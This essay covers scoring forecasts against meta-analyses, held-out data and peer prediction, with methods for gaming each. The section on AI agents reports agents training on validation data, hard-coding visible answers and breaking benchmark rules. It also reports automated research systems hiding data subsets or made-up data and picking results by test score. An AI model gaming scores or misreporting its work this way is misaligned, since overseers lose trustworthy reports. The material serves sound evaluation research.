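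A later meta-analysis can serve as the answer only if there are other studies of the same question. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) looked for replications of 89 medical studies with more than 2,000 citations each. It accepted a meta-analysis as a replication if it covered the same kind of patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Only 24 of the studies had an eligible replication, and 17 of those replications were meta-analyses. Ordinary papers are likely to have less follow-up than these famous ones.

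### How the studies combine

As in the earlier example with two studies, the usual method gives each study a weight of one over its squared standard error. Analysts call this inverse-variance weighting, because the squared standard error is the variance of the estimate. Suppose three studies of the same question have these results:

| Study | Effect (d) | Standard error | Fixed-effect share | Random-effects share |
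|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8% | 18% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 18% | 30% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 73% | 52% |

1. Fixed effect. Assume that all three studies measure one true effect and differ only because of sampling error. The weights are 11.1, 25 and 100, so the combined estimate is (11.1 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.10) / 136.1 = 0.20. Its standard error is 1/√136.1 = 0.086, and its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.36.

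2. Disagreement. Take each study's squared distance from the combined estimate, multiply it by the study's weight, and add up the results. The total is 3.78. If there were only one true effect, it would average 2, which is one less than the number of studies.

3. Random effects. Now assume that the true effect itself varies from study to study. To estimate the variance of the true effects, divide the excess of 1.78 by 57.1, which is the sum of the weights minus the sum of their squares over their sum. This gives 0.031. Add 0.031 to each study's variance and recalculate the weights. The combined estimate is now 0.28, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.57.

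Adding the same amount to every variance makes the weights more equal, so small studies gain influence, which is a drawback if they exaggerate. In simulations for *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*, Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek (2025) found that random-effects averages were more biased than a simpler weighted average. A scorer also has to announce the model in advance, because the choice of model here changes the answer from 0.20 to 0.28.

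### Comparing meta-analyses with large replications

*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) compares meta-analyses with large replications on 15 topics in psychology. In each replication, many laboratories followed a plan registered in advance and published their results regardless of the outcome. The meta-analytic effect differed significantly from the replication effect in 12 of the 15 pairs and was, on average, almost three times as large.

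*Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same pairs. Its figures imply an average effect of about 0.42 in the meta-analyses and 0.16 in the replications. In seven pairs the replication found no significant effect, and in all seven the random-effects meta-analysis found one.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues replied in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (2022) that the meta-analyses were still informative. The meta-analytic and replication estimates had a correlation of 0.72, so topics with larger meta-analytic effects tended to have larger replication effects. A scorer who only wants to know which of two effects is larger could therefore get some use from an inflated meta-analysis.

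They also argued that the two methods cover different populations and procedures. One of the 15 topics was whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to have a real one. The original participants were non-Muslim British students who imagined talking to a British Muslim. Of the 35 sites in the replication, 34 also used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries and prejudice against Muslims probably varied between them. The studies in the meta-analysis used groups chosen to suit each country. In another case, Lewis and a coauthor repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. They removed small differences in procedure over four more replications, and the effect rose to 0.71.

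If this objection holds, the meta-analysis and the replication estimate different quantities. The meta-analysis estimates the average effect across the ways researchers have chosen to study a question, while the replication estimates the effect under one protocol. A forecaster needs to know which one the scorer will use.

Research on infants shows how much a meta-analysis's answer can depend on which results it includes and whether they are reported correctly. A meta-analysis of 51 results found that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with infants, with an effect size of 0.67. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found that this meta-analysis had misreported some effects and included experiments it should have left out. The corrected and enlarged version, with 112 results,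 gave 0.35, the same as a replication by 69 laboratories. Although the averages matched, older babies showed a stronger preference than younger ones in the replication but not in the meta-analysis.

In the other, less reassuring case, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined 138 results on whether infants prefer a character who helps over one who hinders, and got an effect of 0.33 (*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*). In the replication, by 37 laboratories, 49% of infants chose the helper, so there was no sign of a preference. The replication used only videos, and the babies were about eight months old on average. Most of the earlier results came from live shows, and the average age was about 13 months. These differences might explain the gap, but nobody has shown that they do.

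Medicine seems to do better. Da Costa and colleagues compared effects in highly cited studies with those in the replications they found, mostly meta-analyses, and the average ratio was 1.03. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* reports that small trials exaggerated the benefits of treatment compared with large ones, by a ratio of 0.85 in the odds of a bad outcome. The combined estimates still largely agreed with the large trials, which get most of the weight when they exist. Small trials published before the first large one exaggerated more (0.81), so a scorer who resolves a forecast early will tend to use a more inflated estimate.

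### Publication bias

The usual explanation for inflated meta-analyses is publication bias, meaning that significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and 1,000 teams each run a study with 50 people per group. About 72 teams get significant positive estimates, which average 0.48, and the other 928 estimates average 0.07. If journals publish all 72 but only a fifth of the others, the average published effect is 0.19, nearly twice the true effect. Adding more studies published in the same way would narrow the interval around 0.19 without moving it toward 0.10.

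If we knew that significant results were five times as likely to be published, we could count each published nonsignificant result five times and get back to 0.10. In practice the ratio is unknown, so selection models estimate it from the published studies by finding the combination of true effect and publication rates that best fits their p-values.

Regression-based corrections use the link between effects and standard errors. A small study needs a large effect to be significant, so publication bias makes small studies look more impressive than large ones. The analyst fits a line,

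effect = a + b × standard error,

and takes a, the predicted effect of a study with no sampling error, as the corrected estimate. The most common version, PET-PEESE, replaces the standard error with its square if a is significantly above zero. Applied to the three studies in the table, the line gives a = −0.16. Nobody should trust a line through three points, but it shows how far this kind of correction can move the answer.

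Lewis and colleagues tested whether publication bias could explain the whole gap that Kvarven and colleagues had found. In 13 of the meta-analyses, they discarded every significant positive result, as if each had been published only because of publication bias. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight of the 13 the remaining studies still gave a larger effect than the replication. This is good evidence that something else contributes, but it isn't conclusive, because authors may also inflate nonsignificant results, for instance by reporting the most favorable of several outcomes.

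### How well the corrections work

Kvarven and colleagues tried three corrections and concluded that none substantively improved the meta-analyses. Bartoš and colleagues tested more methods on the same 15 pairs. In the table, "average error" is the average of the correction's estimate minus the replication's, and "typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference.

| Method | Effect compared with replication | Average error | Typical error | Effects found in the 7 pairs where the replication found none |
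|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, no correction | 2.59 times | 0.26 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Selection model (3PSM) | 2.19 times | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 times | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1 |
| RoBMA-PSMA | 1.16 times | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1 |

PET-PEESE removed most of the average error but was nearly as far off on a typical topic as no correction. It also missed four of the eight effects that the replications found. RoBMA-PSMA, which Bartoš and colleagues developed, averages 36 models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. It had the smallest typical error of the four, but in 12 of the 15 pairs the evidence it gave was too weak to tell whether there was an effect.

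Fifteen topics is a small sample, and the corrections can fail badly on any one of them. When Li and colleagues applied a selection model to the 51 original results on infant speech, the estimate rose from 0.69 to 0.92, further from the replication's 0.35. When they instead assumed that significant positive results were 4.7 times as likely to be published as other results, a ratio estimated from other meta-analyses of child development, the gap between meta-analysis and replication fell from 0.36 to 0.06. For studies of helpers and hinderers, the same assumption only reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.24.

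Simulations are a weak guide for choosing a correction. Bartoš and colleagues point out that selection models do well in simulations partly because the simulated journals behave exactly as the models assume. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) describes many earlier simulation studies as impossible to compare and proposes a shared set of tests.

### The best report is the biased one

Under squared error, forecasters score best by including in their estimates whatever bias they expect in the meta-analysis. Suppose the true effect is 0.16 and forecasters expect the meta-analysis to report 0.42, as in the averages from the 15 topics. If the meta-analysis has a standard error of 0.10, a forecaster who reports 0.16 will beat one who reports 0.42 only about 10% of the time on a single claim. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by studying which literatures are the most inflated.

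A scorer could subtract the average error of 0.26 from every meta-analysis's estimate. On the 15 topics, this would reduce the typical error from 0.31 to 0.17, about as low as RoBMA-PSMA's. But that comparison makes the subtraction look better than it is, because the replications were used to find the right amount to subtract, and 0.26 would be far too much in a field like clinical medicine. Forecasters would also score better if they knew which topics have more bias than average.

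PET-PEESE may be more useful to a scorer than its typical error suggests, because it reduces bias but adds noise, and only noise averages out over many claims. A scorer with hundreds of claims might accept the added noise, but with ten claims, too many of the comparisons would depend on luck.

All of this assumes that the replications measured the true effects. If their standardized procedures weakened some of the effects, as Lewis and colleagues suspect, then the meta-analyses are less biased than they look, and a correction that makes them match the replications is too large.

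### When the scored study is part of the answer

A meta-analysis usually includes the study whose author is being scored, which pulls the answer toward that author's estimate. If the study has a share s of the total weight, its distance from the answer is multiplied by 1 − s, and the squared penalty by (1 − s)². In the medical meta-analyses that da Costa and colleagues examined, the highly cited study supplied 18% of the patients on average and as many as 42%. If weights follow the number of patients, the penalty would be about 67% of its full size at the average share and 34% at the highest.

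The remedy is to recalculate the meta-analysis without the scored study. Da Costa and colleagues could do this for 10 of 14 meta-analyses, and doing so changed none of their verdicts on whether a study had replicated. But those verdicts depended on significance and overlapping intervals, and a squared-error score would have changed at least slightly in every case.

Leaving a study out can also make the answer worse. In the three-study example, study C is the largest and probably the most accurate. Without it, the fixed-effect estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.46, and C's author, who reported 0.10, receives a penalty of 0.13 instead of 0.009.

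Forecasters who did none of the studies can exploit a similar overlap. Suppose studies already in print average 0.40 and will have 80% of the weight in the final meta-analysis. A forecaster who expects new studies to average 0.10 should report 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34. Most of that score would reward adding up published results. A scorer can prevent this by counting only studies that began after the forecast, but the wait will be longer and the answer noisier.

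### Flooding, steering and withholding

An agent can make the literature agree more closely with its estimate by publishing papers of its own. Suppose it publishes ten papers that each report an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20. Adding these to the three studies in the example raises the fixed-effect estimate from 0.20 to 0.39. If all ten papers analyze the same survey, they contain little more information than one paper, but the basic formula counts them as ten independent studies.

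Papers of this kind are already appearing in large numbers. Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted formulaic articles that each used NHANES, a US health survey with open data, to link a single factor to a disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. They suspected that AI tools had helped to produce these articles. The increase did not require anyone to game a forecast. Because large surveys produce small standard errors, a regression-based correction would treat these papers as the most trustworthy in the literature.

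Inventing data is even easier. In 2022, Andrew Hill and colleagues reexamined their own meta-analysis of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19 and found that the drug's apparent effect on survival depended on trials with a high risk of bias or possible fraud. A correction for publication bias can't fix this, because it relies on the published results being real.

An agent can also withhold unfavorable results. If it runs 20 analyses and releases only the three that support its forecast, a meta-analyst won't see the other 17. Selection models try to correct for missing results, but they generally assume that publication depends on the p-value. An agent that withheld results based on effect size would violate that assumption.

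People who write or choose the meta-analysis have even more influence. The two evaluators in da Costa and colleagues' study, working separately from the same rules, chose the same replication only 36% of the time. They agreed in 91% of cases once each could see the other's choice. If honest evaluators can disagree that often, someone with a stake in the answer could easily bias the choice.

The choice of correction for publication bias can matter most. Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011 as evidence that people can sense the future. With a small set of selection models, the estimated effect was 0.149 and the evidence for it looked strong. The estimate was 0.097 with a larger set, 0.013 with regression-based corrections, and 0.038 with everything combined. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in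 Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) criticizes articles that try several corrections for often reaching no clear conclusion. But a scorer who picks one correction after reading the forecasts can largely decide which forecast wins.

### Defenses

The scorer can publish the rules before anyone makes a forecast. They should specify the search terms, the closing date, which studies qualify, the statistical model and the correction, preferably as code that anyone can run. Fixed rules are a problem when the data turn out to be wrong. Zettersten and colleagues had registered a plan to use the original meta-analysis of infant speech, but departed from it after finding errors in the data. A scorer could allow such repairs if the person making them doesn't know the forecasts.

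Flooding is easier to limit. The scorer can combine all papers that use the same dataset into one result before calculating the weights, and cap any one research group's share of the total weight. An agent can still spread its papers over many datasets and author names.

Another defense is to count only registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. This removes the journal's reason to prefer significant findings and makes it hard for authors to change the analysis afterward. However, an agent can still register many studies with a design that favors its forecast, and most questions have too few registered reports to combine.

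In a prospective meta-analysis, several teams agree to pool their studies before any study has results, so nobody can choose studies by their outcomes. The teams can also agree on the measure and the population. But the scorer has to find teams willing to run new studies and wait for them to finish, and so loses the main advantage of using a meta-analysis.

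## What does a held-out part of the data check?

New studies can take years, but a scorer can get an answer within minutes by hiding part of an existing dataset. Researchers call the hidden records held-out data, or a holdout.

1. Someone other than the analyst divides the records at random, usually into two halves.

2. The analyst receives one half and may explore it freely.

3. The analyst submits an estimate, along with the exact analysis that produced it.

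4. The scorer runs that analysis on the other half. The penalty is the squared difference between the result and the estimate.

### What a split catches

Suppose a treatment has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and each half of the data has 200 treated people and 200 untreated ones. Each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.10. In one half, the largest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.19, and there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant. An analyst who reports only the largest will seem to have found an effect, but the estimate for that outcome in the held-out half will average zero, so a report of 0.19 has an expected penalty 0.036 higher than a report of zero.

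The check works as well after 20,000 analyses as after 20, because the analyst made every choice without seeing the held-out half. The scorer therefore doesn't need to know how many analyses the analyst tried, which makes the check useful for AI agents that fit many models and report one.

It matters who divides the data, because an agent that controls the split can repeat it until the two halves happen to agree. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, warns that a worse solution can win because of a lucky split, and this can happen without any intent to cheat.

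### What both halves share

A random split gives both halves of the data the same faults. Suppose a vitamin has no effect, but the people who take it are richer and therefore healthier, which produces a difference of 0.2 in both halves. As with any biased proxy, the best report includes the bias. The expected squared-error penalty for an honest report of 0 is 0.04 (0.2²) higher than for a report of 0.2, however large the dataset is. An agent can benefit from this bias without knowing about it. If each half has a standard error of 0.10 and the agent reports the estimate from its own half, its expected penalty is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for reporting the true effect.

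Poor measurement has the same effect. If a questionnaire meant to measure depression mostly measures tiredness, it does so in both halves. If everyone in the dataset volunteered online, the held-out half can't show what would happen among people who didn't volunteer. A team that replicates the study in new data can change the questionnaire or recruit different people.

A scorer can make the check harder by holding out whole hospitals, countries or years instead of random records. This tests whether an estimate holds in other places and times. The harder check still won't reveal the error in the vitamin claim if rich people buy more vitamins in every country.

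### The cost in statistical power

Holding out data makes the final test weaker, because that test uses only the held-out records. If a test on the full dataset has 80% power to detect an effect, the same test on half the records has about 51%. Holding out 70% of the records raises the power to about 65% but leaves less data for finding out what to test.

The usual alternative in economics is a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers list their tests before they see any data. This also reduces power, because a plan with 20 tests needs a stricter threshold for each one. Under the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 20, power on the full dataset falls from 80% to about 41%. An analyst who uses half of the data to narrow the 20 tests down to one can run that test on the other half at the ordinary threshold, with 51% power, but this helps only if the analyst picked the right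 test.

*Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) proposes that researchers send their data to an independent third party, who splits it in two. The researchers analyze one part and revise the analysis in response to colleagues, editors and referees. Once a journal accepts the paper, they apply the final method to the other part, and the journal publishes those results. In simulations with realistic settings, this gave more statistical power than a pre-analysis plan. An earlier version, *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects* (2016), adds that researchers can combine splitting with a pre-analysis plan, and that splitting makes them less likely to leave an important hypothesis untested.

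In *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, Anderson and Magruder find that when all hypotheses are alike, an improved version of sample splitting yields 90% as many significant findings as the best possible plan. When some hypotheses are more plausible or important than others, they suggest listing those hypotheses in advance and using a split to test the rest. They applied this hybrid to data from a 2012 study of community-driven development and found that it would have changed the results qualitatively.

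Under Fafchamps and Labonne's proposal, authors have little reason to tamper with the final test, because the journal has already accepted the paper by then. But they can still win acceptance by exaggerating the result from the first part. Penalizing the gap between the two results would remove that advantage.

### Learning the answers from the scores

Everything so far assumes that the scorer uses the held-out data only once. Each score reveals something about the hidden records, so an agent that submits repeatedly can use the scores to fit its answers to those records. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting to the holdout.

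If the penalty is the squared error, an agent can work out a single held-out effect size from two submissions. Suppose the held-out estimate is 0.20. The agent reports 0 and receives a penalty of 0.04, so the estimate must be 0.20 or −0.20. It then reports 0.10 and receives a penalty of 0.01, which rules out −0.20. On its third submission, it can report 0.20 and get a perfect score.

Scores on a long list of yes/no predictions reveal less, because the agent learns only what share was correct. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that still works without the attacker ever looking at the data. Suppose half of the n hidden answers are "yes".

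1. Submit k lists of random answers.

2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.

3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is right slightly more than half of the time, by an average of about 0.4/√n. When the lists vote, their random errors tend to cancel while the small advantage adds up. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), or about 0.22√(k/n) while the gain is small. Four times as many submissions therefore double the gain. With 4,000 hidden answers, the expected scores are:

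| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of kept lists | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

Combining many lists inflates the score much more than choosing the best one does. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

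The attack is slower when each question has many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that with m possible answers, an attacker who knows nothing about the correct answers needs about m times as many submissions to get the same gain.

### A holdout that can answer many questions

An analyst can overfit without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst following a routine that looks sensible. The training half and the holdout each contained 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random variables and a random yes/no label. The analyst kept the variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a prediction rule from the 500 strongest. No rule could be expected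 to be right more than 50% of the time on new data, but this one was right over 63% of the time in both halves. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the variables, it could no longer be used to check them.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout.

1. The analyst asks about some average, such as the accuracy of a prediction rule.

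2. The program calculates it in both halves.

3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.

4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that an analyst can't find the exact holdout result by testing which side of the threshold it falls on. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a rule is right 58% of the time in training and 57% in the holdout, the analyst sees 58%. If the holdout figure is 50%, the analyst sees a noisy figure such as 50.5% and loses one unit of the budget.

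With Thresholdout, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted, and the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables had a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good prediction rule.

The noise and the budget limit how much any one record can influence the answers, an idea from privacy research. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the number of records n, as long as the number of answers that use some of the budget grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this condition as the method's main limit. This limit matters little for a careful analyst, who rarely overfits. An agent that tries to overfit with every question will soon use up the budget, including for any other agents that share the holdout.

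The proof also requires far more data than the simulation used. Under its formula, it would take about 100 million records to guarantee errors below 0.04 on 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say they chose weaker settings for the simulation and didn't intend the proof's values for direct use.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler, because it protects only a leaderboard, a public ranking of contestants by their best score. The organizer chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. If a submission's error rate is lower than the contestant's previous best by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If a contestant's best error rate is 30% and their next submission has a rate of 29.5%, they see 30% again and can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better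 or much worse.

This defeats the voting attack because random lists rarely beat the previous best, and each success makes the next one less likely. With the standard method, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the error is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), which hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset step because it requires an improvement of at least one standard error.

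They tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a contest about predicting photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm but not that it helps. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. Another problem is that a contestant with 50 accounts can collect 50 sets of answers.

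### Why heavy reuse did little harm in contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, has in effect been testing for overfitting since 2010. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data while the contest runs, but their scores on a private part determine who wins. If they had overfitted the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the most popular contests scored by accuracy, the two scores nearly matched. Even among the top 10% of submissions to the four largest contests, the gap was at most about one percentage point. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps, but these had very small test sets or a split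 that wasn't random. In one of them, about 4,000 records came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Other evidence mostly supports this. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study that collected new test images for ImageNet, a heavily used image-recognition benchmark, and found that models kept much the same ranking. But *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows a selection of contests with large gaps and concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard.

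Roelofs and colleagues show that contestants didn't overfit, but not that overfitting was impossible. The largest contest they studied had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. If those examples were yes/no questions, someone could have used that many random lists of answers to raise a public score from 50% to about 58%. But contestants had no reason to try this, because only the private score won prizes. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit.

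Neither protection exists when an agent can submit thousands of times and is rewarded for the same score it sees. The danger is greatest with small test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle contest, had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Random guessing would rarely succeed on those tasks because each answer is a whole grid of colored squares, but a test of 100 yes/no questions would have offered almost no protection.

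### When the hidden part leaks

Information can also reach the analyst without repeated scoring. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) reported such data leakage in 17 fields that use machine learning, affecting 294 papers. Their running list at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems of this kind. These figures come from reviews that found errors, so they don't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole.

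Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three main types of leakage. In one, researchers don't keep the training and held-out data fully separate. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients and 1,000 gene measurements, none of them related to the diagnosis. A researcher looks at all 100 patients, picks the gene with the strongest correlation, and only then splits the data in half. That correlation will be about 0.33 by chance, and it will be about as strong in the held-out half, because those patients were used to pick the gene. If the researcher had picked the gene using only the training half, the held-out correlation would average zero.

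In another type, the model uses information that it wouldn't have in practice, such as whether a patient takes a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. In the third, the test set doesn't represent the population the claim is about, as with the online volunteers.

Correcting leakage can overturn a paper's conclusion. Several prominent political science papers reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers they corrected. After the corrections, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They say nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

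An agent trying to get a high score can create such leaks on purpose, and it may not need access to the hidden file. If the scorer holds out half of a public survey, for example, the agent can download the whole survey. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents look for outside data to help them predict the properties of drug molecules. A filter rejected files that came from the benchmark's own sources and contained between 64% and 89% of the test molecules.

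### AI agents and test data

Agents that can see only their scores have so far overfit little, much like Kaggle contestants. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents build models on eight datasets, using feedback from a validation set of hidden examples. The agents tried up to several hundred versions. Their models showed no noticeable overfitting when tested on separate data for which the agents never received scores.

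Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter form of the Ladder that tells the agent only whether a model beat its previous best. These agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that the scores on five classification tasks were within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of the truth.

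The results changed when agents received the validation data itself and were told to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On some tasks the validation set was also made smaller or had errors added to its labels, which made memorizing more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Often the agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

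To detect this overfitting, Bertran and colleagues summarized each agent's method in at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and asked a fresh agent to rebuild the model from that summary without the validation data. A summary of that length can describe a good method but is too short to hold thousands of memorized answers. The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

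These experiments don't show what happens over thousands of submissions, or when a developer trains an agent on its holdout scores. Each training reward depends on the holdout, so it can reveal something about the hidden records. Even if every run is short and honest, the model's weights can accumulate this information over many runs.

There are already signs of milder overfitting. *AIRA_2* cites earlier experiments on a benchmark of Kaggle-style contests, in which agents chose their final submission by its validation score. The share of contests in which they won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen by the real test score. Part of that gap is ordinary luck, because nobody can reliably pick the submission with the best test score without seeing the scores.

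Ning and colleagues measured the loss directly by freezing each chosen method and scoring it once on test data. On one group of tasks, the best new model code beat the starting model by 4.1% in validation but only 0.3% on the test. On another, the best outside data improved the validation result by 2.2% but made the test result 1.9% worse. They attribute the first drop to luck in choosing among many attempts, and the second to outside data that differed from the test data. When they chose the most promising kind of change for each task, average test results still improved in all three groups of tasks, by 1.1% to 4.2%.

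Agents also differ in whether they copy visible answers into their programs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write a program that recognizes Quran verses in imperfect transcripts of recitations, and scored the programs on examples the agents could see. In each of three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program. These were largely memorized answers. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote in none, and Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's. In a second study, the researchers told both agents that there would be a held-out test and stopped showing them the expected answers. The memorizing disappeared, and Codex had the lower error on the held-out test (0.085 against 0.121). Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

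Telling agents the rules isn't always enough. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents had to improve other language models without training them on the test questions. All the agents showed they understood this restriction, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke the rules on one benchmark. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted mainly to learn how they were scored.

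Sometimes the leak is in the system the developer built around the agent. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to see whether the systems peeked at test data. A method that didn't use the test labels could be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be evidence of peeking. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote.

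But each system also had a step that chose which experiments to report after seeing the test results. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The systems still favored high test scores. The reported result is then again the luckiest of several, which is the problem that splitting the data was meant to solve.

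A reader would have trouble noticing such flaws. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify them from the finished paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the system's logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. A scorer who relies on held-out data should therefore ask for the logs and code, and set aside some data that neither the agent nor the software that selects its results has used.

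## Can people be scored against one another when no answer will ever arrive?

A scorer can hold out data only if someone has collected it. No data show what a rejected policy would have done, and nobody will run most of the replications that SCORE's forecasters judged. But an organizer can still use peer prediction, which means asking several people the same question and paying each according to how their answer compares with the others'. Lehmann advises against these methods whenever the organizer can check the truth. Unlike a bet on the truth, peer prediction gives forecasters a reason to think about one another as well as the question.

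### Paying people to agree

The simplest method, called output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced it in 2004 in a computer game that collected labels for pictures. Two players saw the same picture, typed words for it, and earned points when a word matched. To prevent players from agreeing on a code, the game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture.

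Rewarding people for matching each other's answers works for obvious answers but not for expert ones. In Lehmann's example, a player recognizes an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other player will, so the better choice is to type "lynx". Likewise, a forecaster might find a flaw in a claim but expect 80% of the others to miss it and say "yes". The forecaster would then expect an 80% chance of earning the reward by saying "yes" and only a 20% chance by saying "no".

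Output agreement therefore rewards people for guessing the majority view. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed that an organizer can learn at most what everyone already knows this way. People might still answer honestly if they overestimate how many others share their opinion, a common bias called the false-consensus effect, but the method would then depend on that bias.

### Turning a report into a forecast

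*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed the original peer-prediction method. It rewards a report for how well it helps predict someone else's report. In the paper's example, buyers rate a product.

1. The organizer knows that half of all products are good, that 85% of buyers like a good product, and that 45% like a bad one. Before anyone reports, the chance that a buyer will like a product is 65%.

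2. A buyer reports "liked it" or "disliked it". The organizer uses this report to calculate the chance that another buyer liked the product. It is 71% after "liked it" and 54% after "disliked it".

3. The organizer compares this forecast with the other buyer's report. The first buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report.

| First buyer's report | Score if the other buyer liked it | Score if the other buyer disliked it |
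|---|---|---|
| Liked it | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Disliked it | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A buyer who disliked the product still thinks there is a 54% chance that the other buyer liked it. Under output agreement, this buyer would do best to say "liked it". Here, the honest report does better, with an expected score of −0.69 compared with −0.76 for saying "liked it". The organizer can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to make careful work worth the effort, without changing which report is best.

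If the other buyers are honest, each buyer does best by being honest too. Economists call a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy a Nash equilibrium. There can be other equilibria. If every buyer always says "liked it", each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A buyer who says "disliked it" while the rest say "liked it" scores −0.62, so nobody gains by switching alone. This equilibrium is uninformative because everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they know.

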